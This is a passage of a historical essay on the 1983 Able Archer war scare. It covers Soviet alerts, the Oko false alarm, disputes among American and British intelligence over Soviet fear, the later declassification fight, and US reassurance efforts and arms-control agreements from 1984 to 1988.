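His advice may also have given Moscow better reassurance that week than anything NATO did on purpose. A government about to attack needs its aircraft ready, so leaving them unready is a credible sign that it isn't planning to attack. But nobody at Ramstein intended it that way, and it was hard to see from outside. Ramstein and other bases were also running tests called Salty Nation, in which crews practiced preparing combat aircraft for war, and an observer could have mistaken a test for a real alert. That might be why KGB headquarters believed on 8 or 9 November that American bases had gone on alert, though there is no documentary evidence of the connection.

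### If Minter had raised the alert

Perroots ended his memorandum by asking what might have happened if the air force had begun "a precautionary generation of forces", in which crews would have actually armed and readied aircraft. Several things would have had to happen in turn for this to lead to war.

Minter would have had to give the order. Perroots's memorandum records that Minter asked about it, and the CIA officials confirmed that the decision was his. An intelligence chief who had seen both NSA reports might well have advised him to go ahead.

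Soviet observers would very probably have noticed. The intercept units that covered Autumn Forge had not returned to their bases as they usually did. According to the PFIAB, both the GRU and the KGB told their officers abroad to look for American military activity.

They would also have had to interpret the alert as preparation for an attack. Perroots relied on Gordievsky for this. He said Gordievsky had reported that KGB officers in Moscow decided by March 1983 that Able Archer would be excellent cover for an attack, and that they expected the West to strike from "State Orange", the alert stage that NATO was simulating when Perroots spoke to Minter. No published Soviet file confirms this, and Gordievsky never believed in the threat and knew nothing of the military alert. Warsaw Pact staffs had a good idea of the exercise's script, which makes a misreading less likely. But the script did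 not include real bombs on real aircraft, so knowing it would have reassured them less than usual.

Soviet commanders might next have readied more forces, which would have given NATO a reason to do the same. The CIA officials took this possibility seriously, noting Perroots's concern that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". The evidence that Soviet commanders would have readied more forces is only indirect. They had armed aircraft in response to an exercise in which NATO armed none, so they would probably have responded to a real alert too.

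Finally, Soviet leaders would have had to decide to strike first. A CIA study published by the National Security Archive found in Soviet doctrine "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". A former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces said that a launch order took 13 seconds to reach every site. These sources show that Soviet forces could have carried out a decision to strike first, but nobody has found evidence that anyone proposed one. Soviet doctrine gave the Politburo a part in the decision, but the PFIAB thought Andropov was probably the only man who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons at a moment's notice. It also thought his illness may have incapacitated him.

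The first two steps are well supported, the next two are plausible, and the last is conjecture. Perroots himself wrote that he was unsure whether war had been possible at all.

### Holiday, habit or fear

Sceptics attribute the halt in Soviet flying to the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on Monday 7 November, and American analysts at the time saw nothing odd in a lack of flying around a holiday. Miles says that officers in the missile bunkers heard that the holiday, not Able Archer, made an attack more likely. Perroots thought the holiday had hidden the alert, and suggested moving the exercise to another time of year. But by his account flying had stopped on the Thursday before the holiday, and the PFIAB found that it did not resume until the 11th. The holiday also does not explain why Kutakhov's units in Poland were preparing nuclear weapons, unless Soviet commanders thought that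 an enemy might strike during it, in which case both the holiday and the exercise would have worried them.

Miles also argues that the alerts were a normal response to a large NATO exercise. The PFIAB accepted that in earlier years Soviet forces had usually collected more intelligence and raised readiness at some garrisons, but it considered the 1983 response "unparalleled in scale". The State Department historians did not decide whether the Soviets were afraid, but wrote that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises. The CIA officials noted stronger reactions even to routine NATO training from 1982 to 1984, so the events of November 1983 seem to have been part of a few years of Soviet nervousness rather than a sudden panic.

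Miles thinks the alerts also reminded Washington that Soviet forces were ready. Some CIA analysts similarly suspected that Moscow wanted the Americans to detect its unusual activities and soften their policy. This is a poor explanation for the air alerts, because Soviet commanders concealed the halt in flying and the NSA did not report the preparations in Poland until December. The PFIAB thought Soviet forces might have kept their preparations secret either to launch a surprise attack or to gain a minimum ability to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. The second reason is more likely, given how few forces they readied. The secrecy is also a clear case of the security dilemma, because it was meant to avoid alarming NATO but later helped alarm Perroots.

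The sceptics' best argument is that the alert was limited. Akhromeev said that there was no general alert, and American analysts reasoned in their May 1984 estimate that Moscow would have readied more than selected air units if it had thought an attack possible. The PFIAB objected that the analysts had not said what precautions they would have expected to see, and doubted that American intelligence would have detected all of them. According to Jones and colleagues, a censored passage of the PFIAB report discusses a possible "force-wide" alert. Still, the known Soviet alert was far smaller than the American one during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, according to an NSA history cited by the National Security Archive, the United States had 912 bombers on 15-minute ground alert and another 66 in the air. Soviet commanders would hardly have stopped at one squadron in each regiment if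 they had expected an attack within days, though they might have if they had thought one unlikely but possible.

The date the alert ended is also evidence of whether Soviet officers feared an attack, but the sources disagree on it. Miles, following Barrass, says it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear use, when officers who suspected a disguised attack would have had most reason to stay ready. But the PFIAB wrote that the halt in flying lasted until the 10th and that training returned to normal on the 11th. Yesin placed the missile forces' heightened alert at the climax of the exercise, which also suggests a later end. The later date is better supported for the air units in East Germany, though different forces may have stood down on different days. Even if the 9th is right, Rupp said that was the day he told his handlers NATO was not preparing for war, so Soviet commanders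 may have relaxed because of his message.

On 11 November Ustinov told senior officers in Moscow that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares". The PFIAB thought he might have meant an attack disguised as an exercise, but the phrase is too general to prove it.

### The false alarm of 26 September

Six weeks before the exercise, the satellite system Oko falsely reported a mass launch. Oko was about a year old and could give at most 25 minutes' warning. Petrov dismissed the alarm at once, and the General Staff in Moscow immediately agreed.

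Miles's argument that frightened officers would have challenged Petrov is stronger because, as he notes, the commanders of the missile defence forces worried most that information would reach the leadership too slowly. But he also says the episode shows how little Soviet policymakers trusted their own technology. An officer who distrusts a new system will doubt its alarms even if he fears an attack. In interviews years later, Petrov said that the system had shown only five missiles and that he thought a real attack would involve far more. Someone who expected an American first strike could have reasoned the same way.

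An example with invented numbers shows how much the dismissal can prove. Suppose that Oko would certainly detect a real attack but also gave a false alarm on one night in a hundred. An officer who thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that night should raise his estimate to about 1 percent after the alarm. An officer who was ten times more worried should raise his to about 9 percent, and would still think the alarm was probably false. Only an officer who already thought an attack quite likely, say a 1 in 10 chance, should conclude that the alarm was probably real.

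The incident is therefore good evidence that Petrov and his superiors did not think an attack was likely on any given night. It is weaker evidence about milder fears. Even a 9 percent chance of nuclear war would have been a strong reason to check further, though, so the General Staff's quick agreement suggests that its officers thought the risk was lower than that. The incident also does not show how they would have reacted in November. If Oko had given the same false alarm on the 9th, when NATO was rehearsing nuclear strikes and Soviet forces were expecting trouble, Petrov's superiors would have had more reason to hesitate.

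## How Western intelligence judged Soviet fear

American and British intelligence officials disagreed for more than six years about what the Soviet alerts meant. In 1984 analysts in Washington judged that Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) judged that some of them had feared an American attack. The board had later reports that the analysts lacked, but it also reasoned differently about the evidence both had. The board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) is the fullest account of the disagreement, although censors removed much of its material on British reporting and intercepts.

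### First readings in Washington

On 14 November 1983, three days after Able Archer ended, the Defense Department and the CIA finished a long-planned comparison of American and Soviet nuclear forces, which the National Security Archive (2013) later published. The analysts admitted that they had given limited attention to the factors Soviet planners would consider most important, and had implicitly assumed that Soviet assessments were "similar to our own", an error known as mirror-imaging. They also wrote that they did not know what would convince Soviet leaders that an American strike was imminent.

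In late December a CIA paper concluded that Moscow did not expect a military confrontation soon but was worried about the balance of forces five to ten years ahead. It judged that Soviet leaders had good reasons to exaggerate the danger of war, such as stopping the new missiles, dividing NATO and making Reagan look like a warmonger. It also reported that one Western visitor had found "an obsessive fear of war" in Moscow. According to the State Department, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, reached much the same conclusion in January 1984.

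The distinction between present and future danger was sound and fits what Andropov told Mielke in 1981 about a slow contest for superiority. But the CIA's analysts also wrote that Soviet policy came from prudent calculation, not "sudden swells of fear or anger". The PFIAB pointed out that American intelligence had too few sources in the Kremlin to know this.

### The British warning

Britain had a better source in Gordievsky. By 20 March 1984, defence intelligence staff were commenting on a paper for the Joint Intelligence Committee called "Soviet Concern About a Surprise NATO Attack", and on 10 April the prime minister's private secretary took up the subject. Britain also gave the Americans a report that drew on Gordievsky's account of Soviet paranoia about a first strike and included the passage on Able Archer's new procedures. In March, Herbert Meyer, vice chairman of the National Intelligence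 Council, which produces agreed estimates for the US government, circulated the report to the CIA's leaders.

The British did not all agree. The Foreign Office was sure that something was wrong, while some officials in the Ministry of Defence were sceptical. The British ambassador, Oliver Wright, took the matter to Lawrence Eagleburger, the State Department's under secretary for political affairs. An officer from the department's intelligence bureau had given Eagleburger a sceptical briefing, which the officer later told the board was meant to "discourage the British". Wright's case was also weaker because he was not entirely clear about the events and his best-informed aide was abroad.

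Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office wanted to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. The suspicion had some basis, since Fischer found that Thatcher did use the war scare to try to change Reagan's thinking about the Soviet Union. But the report she passed on could still have been true. The suspicion gave American officials a reason to discount the warning without examining it.

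### The estimate of May 1984

The British concerns prompted a formal review. On 18 May 1984 the US agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE), an agreed judgement on an urgent question. The estimate, written mainly by Fritz Ermarth, covered several months of unusual Soviet activity, including a large naval exercise in the Norwegian Sea, a record number of SS-20 launches, the dispersal of missile submarines and pressure on the air corridors to Berlin. Several intelligence officers told the board that its purpose was to explain these recent events, not to review the reports of Soviet fear that had accumulated since 1981.

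The analysts wrote that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. Their main reasons were that Soviet forces as a whole had not gone on alert or otherwise prepared for war, and that Soviet diplomats had shown no fear in private. They thought each unusual action had a military or political purpose that was enough to explain it. They knew about the KGB's orders to look for signs of an attack, but concluded that the regime's own propaganda had "reverberated in Soviet security bureaucracies".

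The analysts wrote that they were uncertain how Soviet leaders saw the United States and how the Politburo made decisions. They had also been unable to examine in detail how the Soviets might have interpreted recent NATO exercises and reconnaissance flights. Deep in the text they conceded that a genuine Soviet worry about an attack in the near future was "conceivable". They suggested that such a worry might arise if Soviet officers assumed that Americans shared their own belief in surprise and in hiding attacks behind exercises. The PFIAB later favoured a similar explanation, but the analysts did not tell readers how likely it was or what would follow if it were true.

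The National Security Archive objects that Soviet officials had expressed fear in private, and cites Andropov's remark to Harriman about a dangerous "red line". But the analysts were writing about diplomatic exchanges in the previous six months, and Harriman had visited in June 1983 as a private citizen. The Archive also cites two sources who told Matlock that relations were dangerous and that officials were obsessed with war. Their accounts are harder to dismiss as evidence of Soviet fear, though they may not count as diplomatic exchanges either.

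Ten days after the estimate, the State Department had prepared a version for Britain and the other NATO allies with every reference to Able Archer removed, even though Britain had raised the alarm about the Soviet response to that exercise. Whatever the reason for the cuts, they made it less likely that the officers who planned NATO's exercises would think about how the exercises looked to the Soviet side.

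### Casey's memorandum

On 19 June William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan and his senior advisers a memorandum that described a "rather stunning array of indicators" of growing Soviet aggressiveness. The CIA's warning staff, whose job was to look for signs of war, had compiled it over a longer period than the estimate covered. Soviet authorities were running civil defence drills, calling up more reservists and converting tractor plants to make tanks. The army had also stopped sending its trucks to help with the harvest. (The PFIAB thought this had last happened before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, while two CIA officials wrote in 1989 that it had not happened since the Second World War.)

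Casey argued that a bluffing government tries to impose burdens on its opponent while bearing few itself. These measures angered consumers and soldiers and used up military resources, so he thought they added "a dimension of genuineness" to the Soviet expressions of concern. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the burden of a measure shows only that somebody thought it worth the sacrifice. The two CIA officials suggested in 1989 that Andropov might have promised the armed forces more resources and better civil defence in return for supporting his rise to power. That would explain some of the spending even if Soviet leaders did not fear an attack.

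The day after Casey's memorandum, Ermarth and his colleague David McManis drafted talking points for him. They suggested that he tell McFarlane and the secretaries of state and defence that he had not meant to imply any immediate danger of hostile Soviet action. About a month later somebody leaked the memorandum to the *Washington Times*.

McFarlane had by then asked for a new estimate of the challenges Moscow might pose over the next six months. In August the analysts repeated their May conclusion almost word for word, but they were now very concerned that Moscow might try to influence the presidential election. The national intelligence officer for warning thought the draft too categorical. The rules did not allow him to say so in the estimate, so he wrote to its drafter, with no visible effect. The board noticed a standing conflict between the warning staff and the Soviet specialists.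 The warning staff were mostly military officers on two-year postings who were not trained in Soviet affairs, and they often lost disagreements with the specialists.

### Changing views, 1985 to 1988

Gordievsky escaped from the Soviet Union in 1985. That October, a restricted group of American officials received a report based on his debriefing, along with documents from KGB headquarters. The official view of Soviet fear then shifted back and forth.

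| Date | Document | Judgement on Soviet fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1985 | National estimate on Soviet deception | The KGB's orders probably reflected leaders' real concerns; Moscow was unlikely to have meant them to leak |
| By June 1986 | CIA study of how the Warsaw Pact expected NATO to start using nuclear weapons | Unclear how far the fear was real and how far Soviet agencies exploited it |
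| December 1987 | National estimate on Soviet nuclear forces | Top leaders on the whole did not see a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect |
| February 1988 | Annex to a national estimate on Soviet intelligence | RYaN arose from political concern at a high level, and the information about it was reliable |
| December 1988 | New edition of the estimate on nuclear forces | Leaders had not taken precautions that would have been an appropriate response to such a fear |

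Very few people had access to the February 1988 annex. The December estimate went to many more readers and repeated the old doubts, so an official who relied on it would not have known that the agencies had accepted the reports about RYaN ten months earlier.

### Perroots's letter and the PFIAB

Perroots tried to reopen the question in his letter of January 1989. He wrote that for six months after Able Archer he had been "on a soapbox" about the exercise, raising the matter at a conference of senior military intelligence officers and with anyone cleared to hear. Decision-makers found it hard to believe the Soviets could have reacted seriously to such a "benign" exercise. The agencies kept answering that they would have detected more if the alert had been real. He thought this might be "whistling through the graveyard", because nobody was sure the agencies had looked hard enough.

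Two CIA officials drafted the reply. They accepted that Perroots had received poor support in 1983, but wrote that he had raised no new issues and that the 1984 estimates had reached the same broad conclusions as the 1988 estimate. The board found this puzzling, since the analysts had dismissed the war scare in 1984 and accepted it in 1988. It also found that the officials were wrong to say the 1984 estimates had explained Soviet anxiety partly by the deaths of three general secretaries, because Chernenko, the last of the three, died seven months after the second estimate.

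Ermarth, now chairman of the National Intelligence Council, sent the reply on to the director of the CIA with a covering note. "The failing here was not grave," he wrote of the 1984 estimate, which was mainly his own work. His defence rested on what analysts knew about how the Soviet Union would prepare for war. The August 1984 estimate had expressed high confidence that they would detect the large movements of supplies that Soviet doctrine required, and they had seen none. By 2003 Ermarth had softened. *Countdown to Declassification* (Jones 2013) quotes him as writing that later historical work suggested the PFIAB "had a point", and that the government should declassify as much of the board's report as possible.

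The board delivered that report on 15 February 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Anne Armstrong chaired the board, and Nina Stewart, its acting executive director, was the report's main author. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or counterattack after one, and that the estimates had given the president an understated view of the danger.

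The board wrote only that the United States "may have inadvertently" put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It called its account "a plausible interpretation" based on a "sizable, but incomplete, body of evidence", and hoped to prompt a fresh analysis rather than have the final word. It wrote that the depth of Soviet concern over Able Archer was "difficult to gauge". It also admitted that its confidence came partly from information that analysts did not have in 1984, and that those analysts might reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation.

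The board mainly criticized the analysts' method. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was, and estimate the harm if the government wrongly rejected it. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst in 1984 put the chance of real Soviet fear at 10 percent and thought that, if the fear was real, a badly timed exercise would carry a 1 in 100 risk of nuclear war. Ignoring the fear would then mean a 1 in 1,000 risk of war, while allowing for it might only mean moving an exercise by two weeks. The case for a concession is weaker if it means delaying the Pershing II, because that would give the Soviet government what its propaganda was meant to achieve. The board's method is most useful for minor precautions, and Washington could have taken several of those without deciding whether Moscow was bluffing.

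The board and the analysts also combined evidence in opposite ways. The analysts explained each Soviet action separately, which would make a common cause almost impossible to detect. The board chose to treat the actions as a pattern, which risks mistaking coincidences for a plan. It did not recheck every indicator, but it followed up one. In August 1984 the analysts had attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a single exercise, but the posts stayed in operation long after the exercise ended.

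Fischer later criticised the board's report in an article called "Scolding Intelligence". He cannot have been disputing that the Soviet alarm was sincere, because his 1997 study had concluded that this view was closer to the truth. The study does reveal a large gap in the board's work. Fischer listed American air and naval operations near Soviet borders among the likely causes of the alarm. The board wrote that it had not specifically matched secret American activity with Soviet reactions, even though it had faulted the intelligence agencies for the same omission.

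The board also recommended interviewing Soviet and East European officials. Most of the officers whom Hines and others interviewed over the next few years remembered tension but no expectation of an attack. The board might have judged Able Archer more cautiously if it could have read those interviews.

### Missing the alerts and misjudging the fear

American intelligence was slow to detect the Soviet alerts, and it misjudged the belief that might have been behind them. Timing and secrecy were partly responsible for the delay, since the most alarming intercept took weeks to report. But the board also found that analysts had made a "potentially dangerous analytic assumption" that a unit's readiness had not changed when they had no information about it. This weakened the main argument of the May estimate, because part of the supposed calm was only a lack of reports. The argument still has some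 force, since a general alert across the Soviet forces would have been much harder to miss than the arming of some squadrons.

By May 1984 analysts knew about most of the alerts, so collecting more intelligence would not have solved the remaining problem. According to the board, they also knew by 1984 that Kryuchkov had told senior KGB officers to prevent a surprise attack, and that missile submarines were on shorter notice. They treated the KGB's secret orders as an echo of public propaganda, which was probably their worst error in reasoning. A secret order cannot frighten Western voters unless somebody leaks it, and a government that wanted its orders to leak could not have controlled when or how. The July 1985 estimate made this point more than a year later.

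Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do, made it easier to underestimate Soviet fear. McFarlane told the board that he found it difficult to believe the Soviets could fear an American strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that many in his administration had assumed that the Russians, like themselves, considered an American first strike unthinkable. The Soviet fear of an attack hidden in an exercise may have come from the same habit, since Warsaw Pact plans had long included such an attack.

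American analysts also knew too little about their own side's military activity. Commanders had considerable freedom in running exercises, and many officials told the board that they could not connect secret American operations with Soviet activity that might have been a response. An analyst could therefore see Soviet air defences go on alert without knowing that American bombers had just flown at them. The FBI reported that some double agents working for the United States had given Moscow material that could be read as showing American plans for a pre-emptive attack, which may have added to Soviet fear. The FBI had also noticed that Soviet intelligence had been collecting more on US military plans since 1982, but this did not reach the analysts who wrote the estimates.

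Gordievsky's reports could have helped, but the need to protect him kept them within a small circle while he was still in London. In August 1986, a year after his escape, the *Washington Post* reported that many senior officials with long experience of East-West relations had still not heard what he said.

These assessments came too late for commanders in Europe. Minter and Perroots had to decide whether to raise the alert on 5 November 1983, more than six months before the first national estimate appeared. The CIA officials conceded in 1989 that such assessments "were not available when most needed". They added that Perroots seemed to believe he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons, and that nobody had a solution to that.

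The May 1984 estimate's central claim, that Soviet leaders did not expect *imminent* war, has held up better than the board's criticism suggests, since no evidence has emerged that they did. But the analysts were too certain, and they were wrong to treat a real fear as propaganda just because the Soviet government was also exploiting it.

### What Reagan made of the reports

A CIA memorandum of 16 December 1988, which the State Department published, records McFarlane's answer to claims that Gordievsky's reporting had changed Reagan's policy. McFarlane said Reagan thought Soviet leaders were either suffering from an odd paranoia that Washington could not afford to worry about or inventing the fear to intimidate him, in which case he had even more reason to ignore it. According to McFarlane, Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his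 second.

The National Security Archive argues that Reagan's diary contradicts McFarlane's account. On 18 November 1983 Reagan called the Soviets paranoid, as McFarlane remembered, but he also wanted to tell them that nobody in Washington meant to attack, so he was not ignoring them. The diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote the entry within a week of the exercise, while McFarlane was speaking five years later. But the passage does not mention Able Archer, so it cannot show that the exercise prompted what he wrote.

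McFarlane's memory is also unreliable on this subject. He told the PFIAB that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer while he was at the White House. In 2009 he told Jones that the Soviet reaction to it had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, and that the two of them had discussed it several times. The earlier answer is more likely to be right, because the president's daily intelligence brief never mentioned the exercise in this period.

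Reagan seems to have taken the later reports more seriously. According to McFarlane, Reagan was surprised by Casey's memorandum and called the events "really scary". Brook-Shepherd writes that in 1985 Reagan read Gordievsky's reports from beginning to end, which was very unusual for him.

### The fight over the records

The public learned of the PFIAB report from Oberdorfer's book in 1991 but could not read it until October 2015, when an appeals panel of officials from several agencies released most of the text. The National Security Archive had requested it in 2004. Jones and colleagues blame the delay on an unnamed agency that never finished its own review and would not let the George H. W. Bush Library do one.

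In February 2021 the State Department published its official history of relations with the Soviet Union from 1983 to 1985, with an appendix containing Perroots's letter, the CIA's reply and McFarlane's recollection. The National Security Archive drew attention to it that week in *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). The Archive then asked the CIA for a copy of the original letter, and sued after the agency sent the document with the letter's entire text blacked out.

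The CIA argued that the letter would reveal intelligence sources and methods that it still used or might use again. The Archive replied that the government had already published the contents. In October 2022 Judge James Boasberg ruled for the agency, finding that the CIA had not been properly involved in the State Department's disclosure, though the editors had thanked CIA staff for arranging access to the records. Tom Blanton, the Archive's director, said that "Kafka would be proud". The appeals court upheld the ruling on 7 June 2024, holding that the earlier publication did not prevent the CIA from withholding its copy (Blutstein 2024, *Court Opinion Issued June 7, 2024*).

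By the time of Boasberg's ruling, the volume had been missing from the State Department's website for months, for what officials said were technical reasons. The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* reports that it returned in January 2025 without the 15 pages on Able Archer. Jones disclosed the removal that November in *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, published in the *Washington Post*. The department told the *Post* that both courts had upheld withholding the information and that it did not have to announce the change. But the lawsuit concerned only the CIA's copy of Perroots's letter, and the appeals court did not address removing pages already in print. The department also removed the CIA's reply, McFarlane's recollection and its own historians' comments.

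On 14 November 2025 the National Security Archive posted copies of the missing pages, so researchers can still read them. The official volume still includes the British passage on how Able Archer 83 differed from earlier exercises, but not the historians' conclusion that the reason for the Soviet response "remains unclear". Errors also spread more easily without the original. The Daily Beast wrote that the deleted section contained a warning that the exercise had brought the United States "closer to nuclear war than most realized". In the published letter, Perroots wrote that it was uncertain how close war had been, or whether war had been possible at all.

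## How Washington tried to reassure Moscow from 1984 to 1988

Reagan started looking for a way to talk to Moscow months before American analysts produced their first estimate of Soviet fear. On 16 November 1983, five days after Able Archer ended, he discussed with Shultz what his diary calls "a pipe line outside the bureaucracy" to the Soviets. On 18 November he wrote that he wanted to tell the Soviets, "without being in any way soft on them", that nobody meant to attack them, and wondered what they had that anyone would want. (The National Security Archive has published both entries.) He seems to have thought that telling them the truth would be enough. But Soviet officers judged the danger by American weapons and their own memories of 1941, which a message could not change.

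Reagan also told Shultz and McFarlane to form a small, secret group to review relations with the Soviet Union. It met over breakfast at the State Department on 19 November. Its members included Vice President Bush, Gates of the CIA, and Matlock, who kept the only copy of its papers. According to the minutes in the Reagan Library's *Saturday Group Notes*, nobody mentioned Able Archer, and nobody proposed sending the message Reagan had described in his diary the day before. Eagleburger came closest, saying that the Soviets could be dangerous when in trouble and unsure of their leadership, and that Washington should try to reduce the potential for miscalculation.

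The group understood why its gestures might fail. Shultz did not expect Moscow to give the administration credit for a recent grain agreement, because the Soviets knew that American farmers wanted it. Gates predicted that the Soviets would attribute any new initiative to election-year politics.

A preliminary paper for the meeting listed three aims to leave out of the stated policy: challenging the legitimacy of the Soviet system, seeking military superiority and forcing the system to collapse. The paper called these aims desirable and said the government had to approach them "in indirect ways". An administration that held these views could not honestly say that it accepted the Soviet government, even though it could honestly promise not to attack the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders who feared for their rule as well as their territory would have had some reason to remain suspicious.

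### The speech of January 1984

Shultz told the group that the administration needed a clear public statement of its policy. Matlock drafted a speech, which Reagan gave on television on 16 January 1984. The White House alerted Dobrynin beforehand and sent the Soviet foreign ministry a text, so Moscow did not learn of the speech from the press, as it had with the "evil empire" speech.

Reagan said that deterrence was essential but was "not the beginning and end" of his policy, and that the United States did not threaten the Soviet Union. He ended the speech by imagining a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and talking about their children (Reagan Library, 1984).

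Reagan also gave some evidence of good intentions, saying that thirty-five years earlier the United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons and had not tried to dominate the world. This was a better argument than a promise, because an aggressive government would have been tempted to use such an advantage. But it concerned Harry Truman's government, and Soviet leaders were worried about Reagan's. His claim that the two countries had never fought each other was weaker still, since American troops had fought Bolshevik forces in northern Russia in 1918 and 1919.

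Reagan also mentioned that NATO had agreed in October to withdraw 1,400 nuclear weapons from Western Europe. Even if NATO deployed every planned missile, he said, it would remove five old weapons for each new one. This was a real reduction, but most of the old weapons had short ranges, and Soviet planners cared more about how quickly a Pershing II could reach its target.

Other passages of the speech would have done little to calm a worried reader in Moscow. Reagan said it was "profoundly mistaken" to speak of an increased danger of conflict, because American strength had made the world safer. He accused the Soviet Union of violating agreements and said a report on the subject would go to Congress within days. In a diary entry from that evening, quoted by the State Department, he wrote that he and his staff had crafted the speech "to counter Soviet propaganda". So he was trying to reassure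 the Soviet government while still arguing with it in front of Western voters.

### How Moscow answered

The official news agency, TASS, said the speech showed no positive change. Two days later Gromyko spoke at the opening of a conference in Stockholm, where 35 states were to negotiate confidence-building measures, agreed steps that make peaceful military activity easier to recognise. According to the translation in the Reagan Library's *Statements*, he called American talk of negotiation "a verbal cover-up" while the missiles were still arriving. He said the Soviet Union would return to the situation before the deployment if NATO did the same.

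His objection had some merit. Reagan had just said that the deployment would continue for five years unless the two sides reached an agreement. A Soviet planner who believed every friendly word in the speech still had to prepare for more missiles, and for whoever might control them after Reagan left office. Halting the deployment would have answered the objection, but NATO governments had spent four years defending the missiles against Soviet pressure and would have seen a halt as a defeat.

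Gromyko also had reasons to dismiss the speech whatever he thought of it. Soviet negotiators had recently walked out of the missile talks, and the campaign against the missiles depended on presenting Reagan as a warmonger. He was less hostile in private. According to a British record published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1984), he began his meeting with the British foreign secretary by attacking the United States, then became reasonable and businesslike. His meeting with the Americans took a similar course, to judge by Time's *Shultz and Gromyko exchange tough words, then five hours of quiet talk*. *Talks ‘blasted away’ by missiles* (1984), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that his language had shocked Western officials, but that he had suggested the two sides might agree to give notice of important manoeuvres.

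Reagan had said that cooperation was built on "deeds, not words", and Gromyko also demanded deeds. Each man was waiting for the other to act first. The speech did more to reassure the NATO allies, whose governments had wanted Reagan to sound more willing to negotiate. Aides to the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said he danced for joy as he read it.

### Night Train 84 and the private channel

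Powell, a senior military aide, described the security dilemma in a December 1983 memorandum about the exercise Night Train 84. He wrote that the exercise "could show strength of purpose" but warned how others might read it. The National Security Archive, which published the memorandum, does not report that anyone changed the exercise because of it. The memorandum is a sign that Powell had begun to think about how an exercise looked from outside, but Soviet officers could not know that.

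According to the Archive, a heavily censored memorandum that Herbert Meyer circulated at the CIA in March 1984 shows that some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises. Such a warning would have taken little effort, and Reagan had already mentioned a similar idea in January. At the Geneva talks, American negotiators had proposed advance notice of missile tests and major exercises, but the talks had stopped. The March suggestion offered a possible way to pursue the idea without them.

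It is less clear how much a warning would have helped. NATO announced Able Archer every year, and the KGB's instructions already covered the possibility of an attack disguised as an exercise. A government planning such an attack would also announce the exercise. Notice could still prevent surprise and give the other side time to ask questions. It would be more useful if observers could check that the aircraft at nearby bases were unarmed.

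The channel outside the bureaucracy took longer than Reagan had probably hoped. On 4 September 1984, nearly ten months after Reagan's diary entry, Matlock (1984), in *Establishing a Private Channel with the Soviets*, was still arguing against Shultz's plan to propose one to Gromyko, which he thought would leave Dobrynin in control of messages in both directions. A private channel, he wrote, would let Soviet leaders compromise without being accused of abandoning their principles. That autumn Matlock (1984) advised Reagan not to write to Chernenko, by then the Soviet leader, and to hold back new initiatives until after the election. This made sense if Moscow would see anything sent earlier as campaigning, but it also stalled the effort to reassure Moscow for part of the year.

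### What the agreements would have covered

The two governments made more progress after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. Between 1986 and 1988 they reached four agreements related to the fears of 1983, though none would have applied to Able Archer.

| Agreement | Main obligation | Able Archer 83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholm Document, September 1986 | 42 days' notice of land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; inspections at short notice | Not covered, because it had too few troops |
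| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | A permanent link between Washington and Moscow for agreed notices | Not covered, though either side could send extra messages voluntarily |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | Destruction of all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Not covered, but removed the Pershing II and the SS-20 |
| Missile launch agreement, May 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Not covered, because nobody launched anything |

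The Stockholm Document strengthened the Helsinki terms of 1975, under which states gave 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops and could choose whether to invite observers. Under the new rules, states had to exchange calendars of their larger exercises for the coming year and invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more. A state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection, and the other state had to admit its inspectors within 36 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

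These rules would have applied to Reforger, but the Soviet Union had already been able to send observers to Reforger in 1983, and the staff exercise afterwards worried people more. Inspectors would have had no right to enter NATO's war headquarters, because states could keep them out of sensitive installations. The document also counted aircraft only when they supported a land exercise, so it would not have covered the Soviet air alert in East Germany and Poland that worried Perroots.

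The Stockholm inspections were a more convincing signal than any of the speeches. Soviet governments had refused for decades to let foreign inspectors examine their forces at home. In August 1986 Marshal Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, went to Stockholm to announce that they would now accept inspections, and a year later American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Accepting inspections would have been very risky for a government secretly preparing an attack. Each inspection was also useful when it was carried out, whereas a speech could be judged only by later events.

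The INF Treaty required even greater concessions. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty eliminated the Pershing II, which Andropov thought might reach its targets in six minutes, and this removed much of the pressure to strike first. It did not make NATO's exercises any easier to interpret. The first Pershing II reached West Germany only after Able Archer had ended, so the treaty would have addressed Soviet leaders' fears about the coming years more than what they saw during the exercise.

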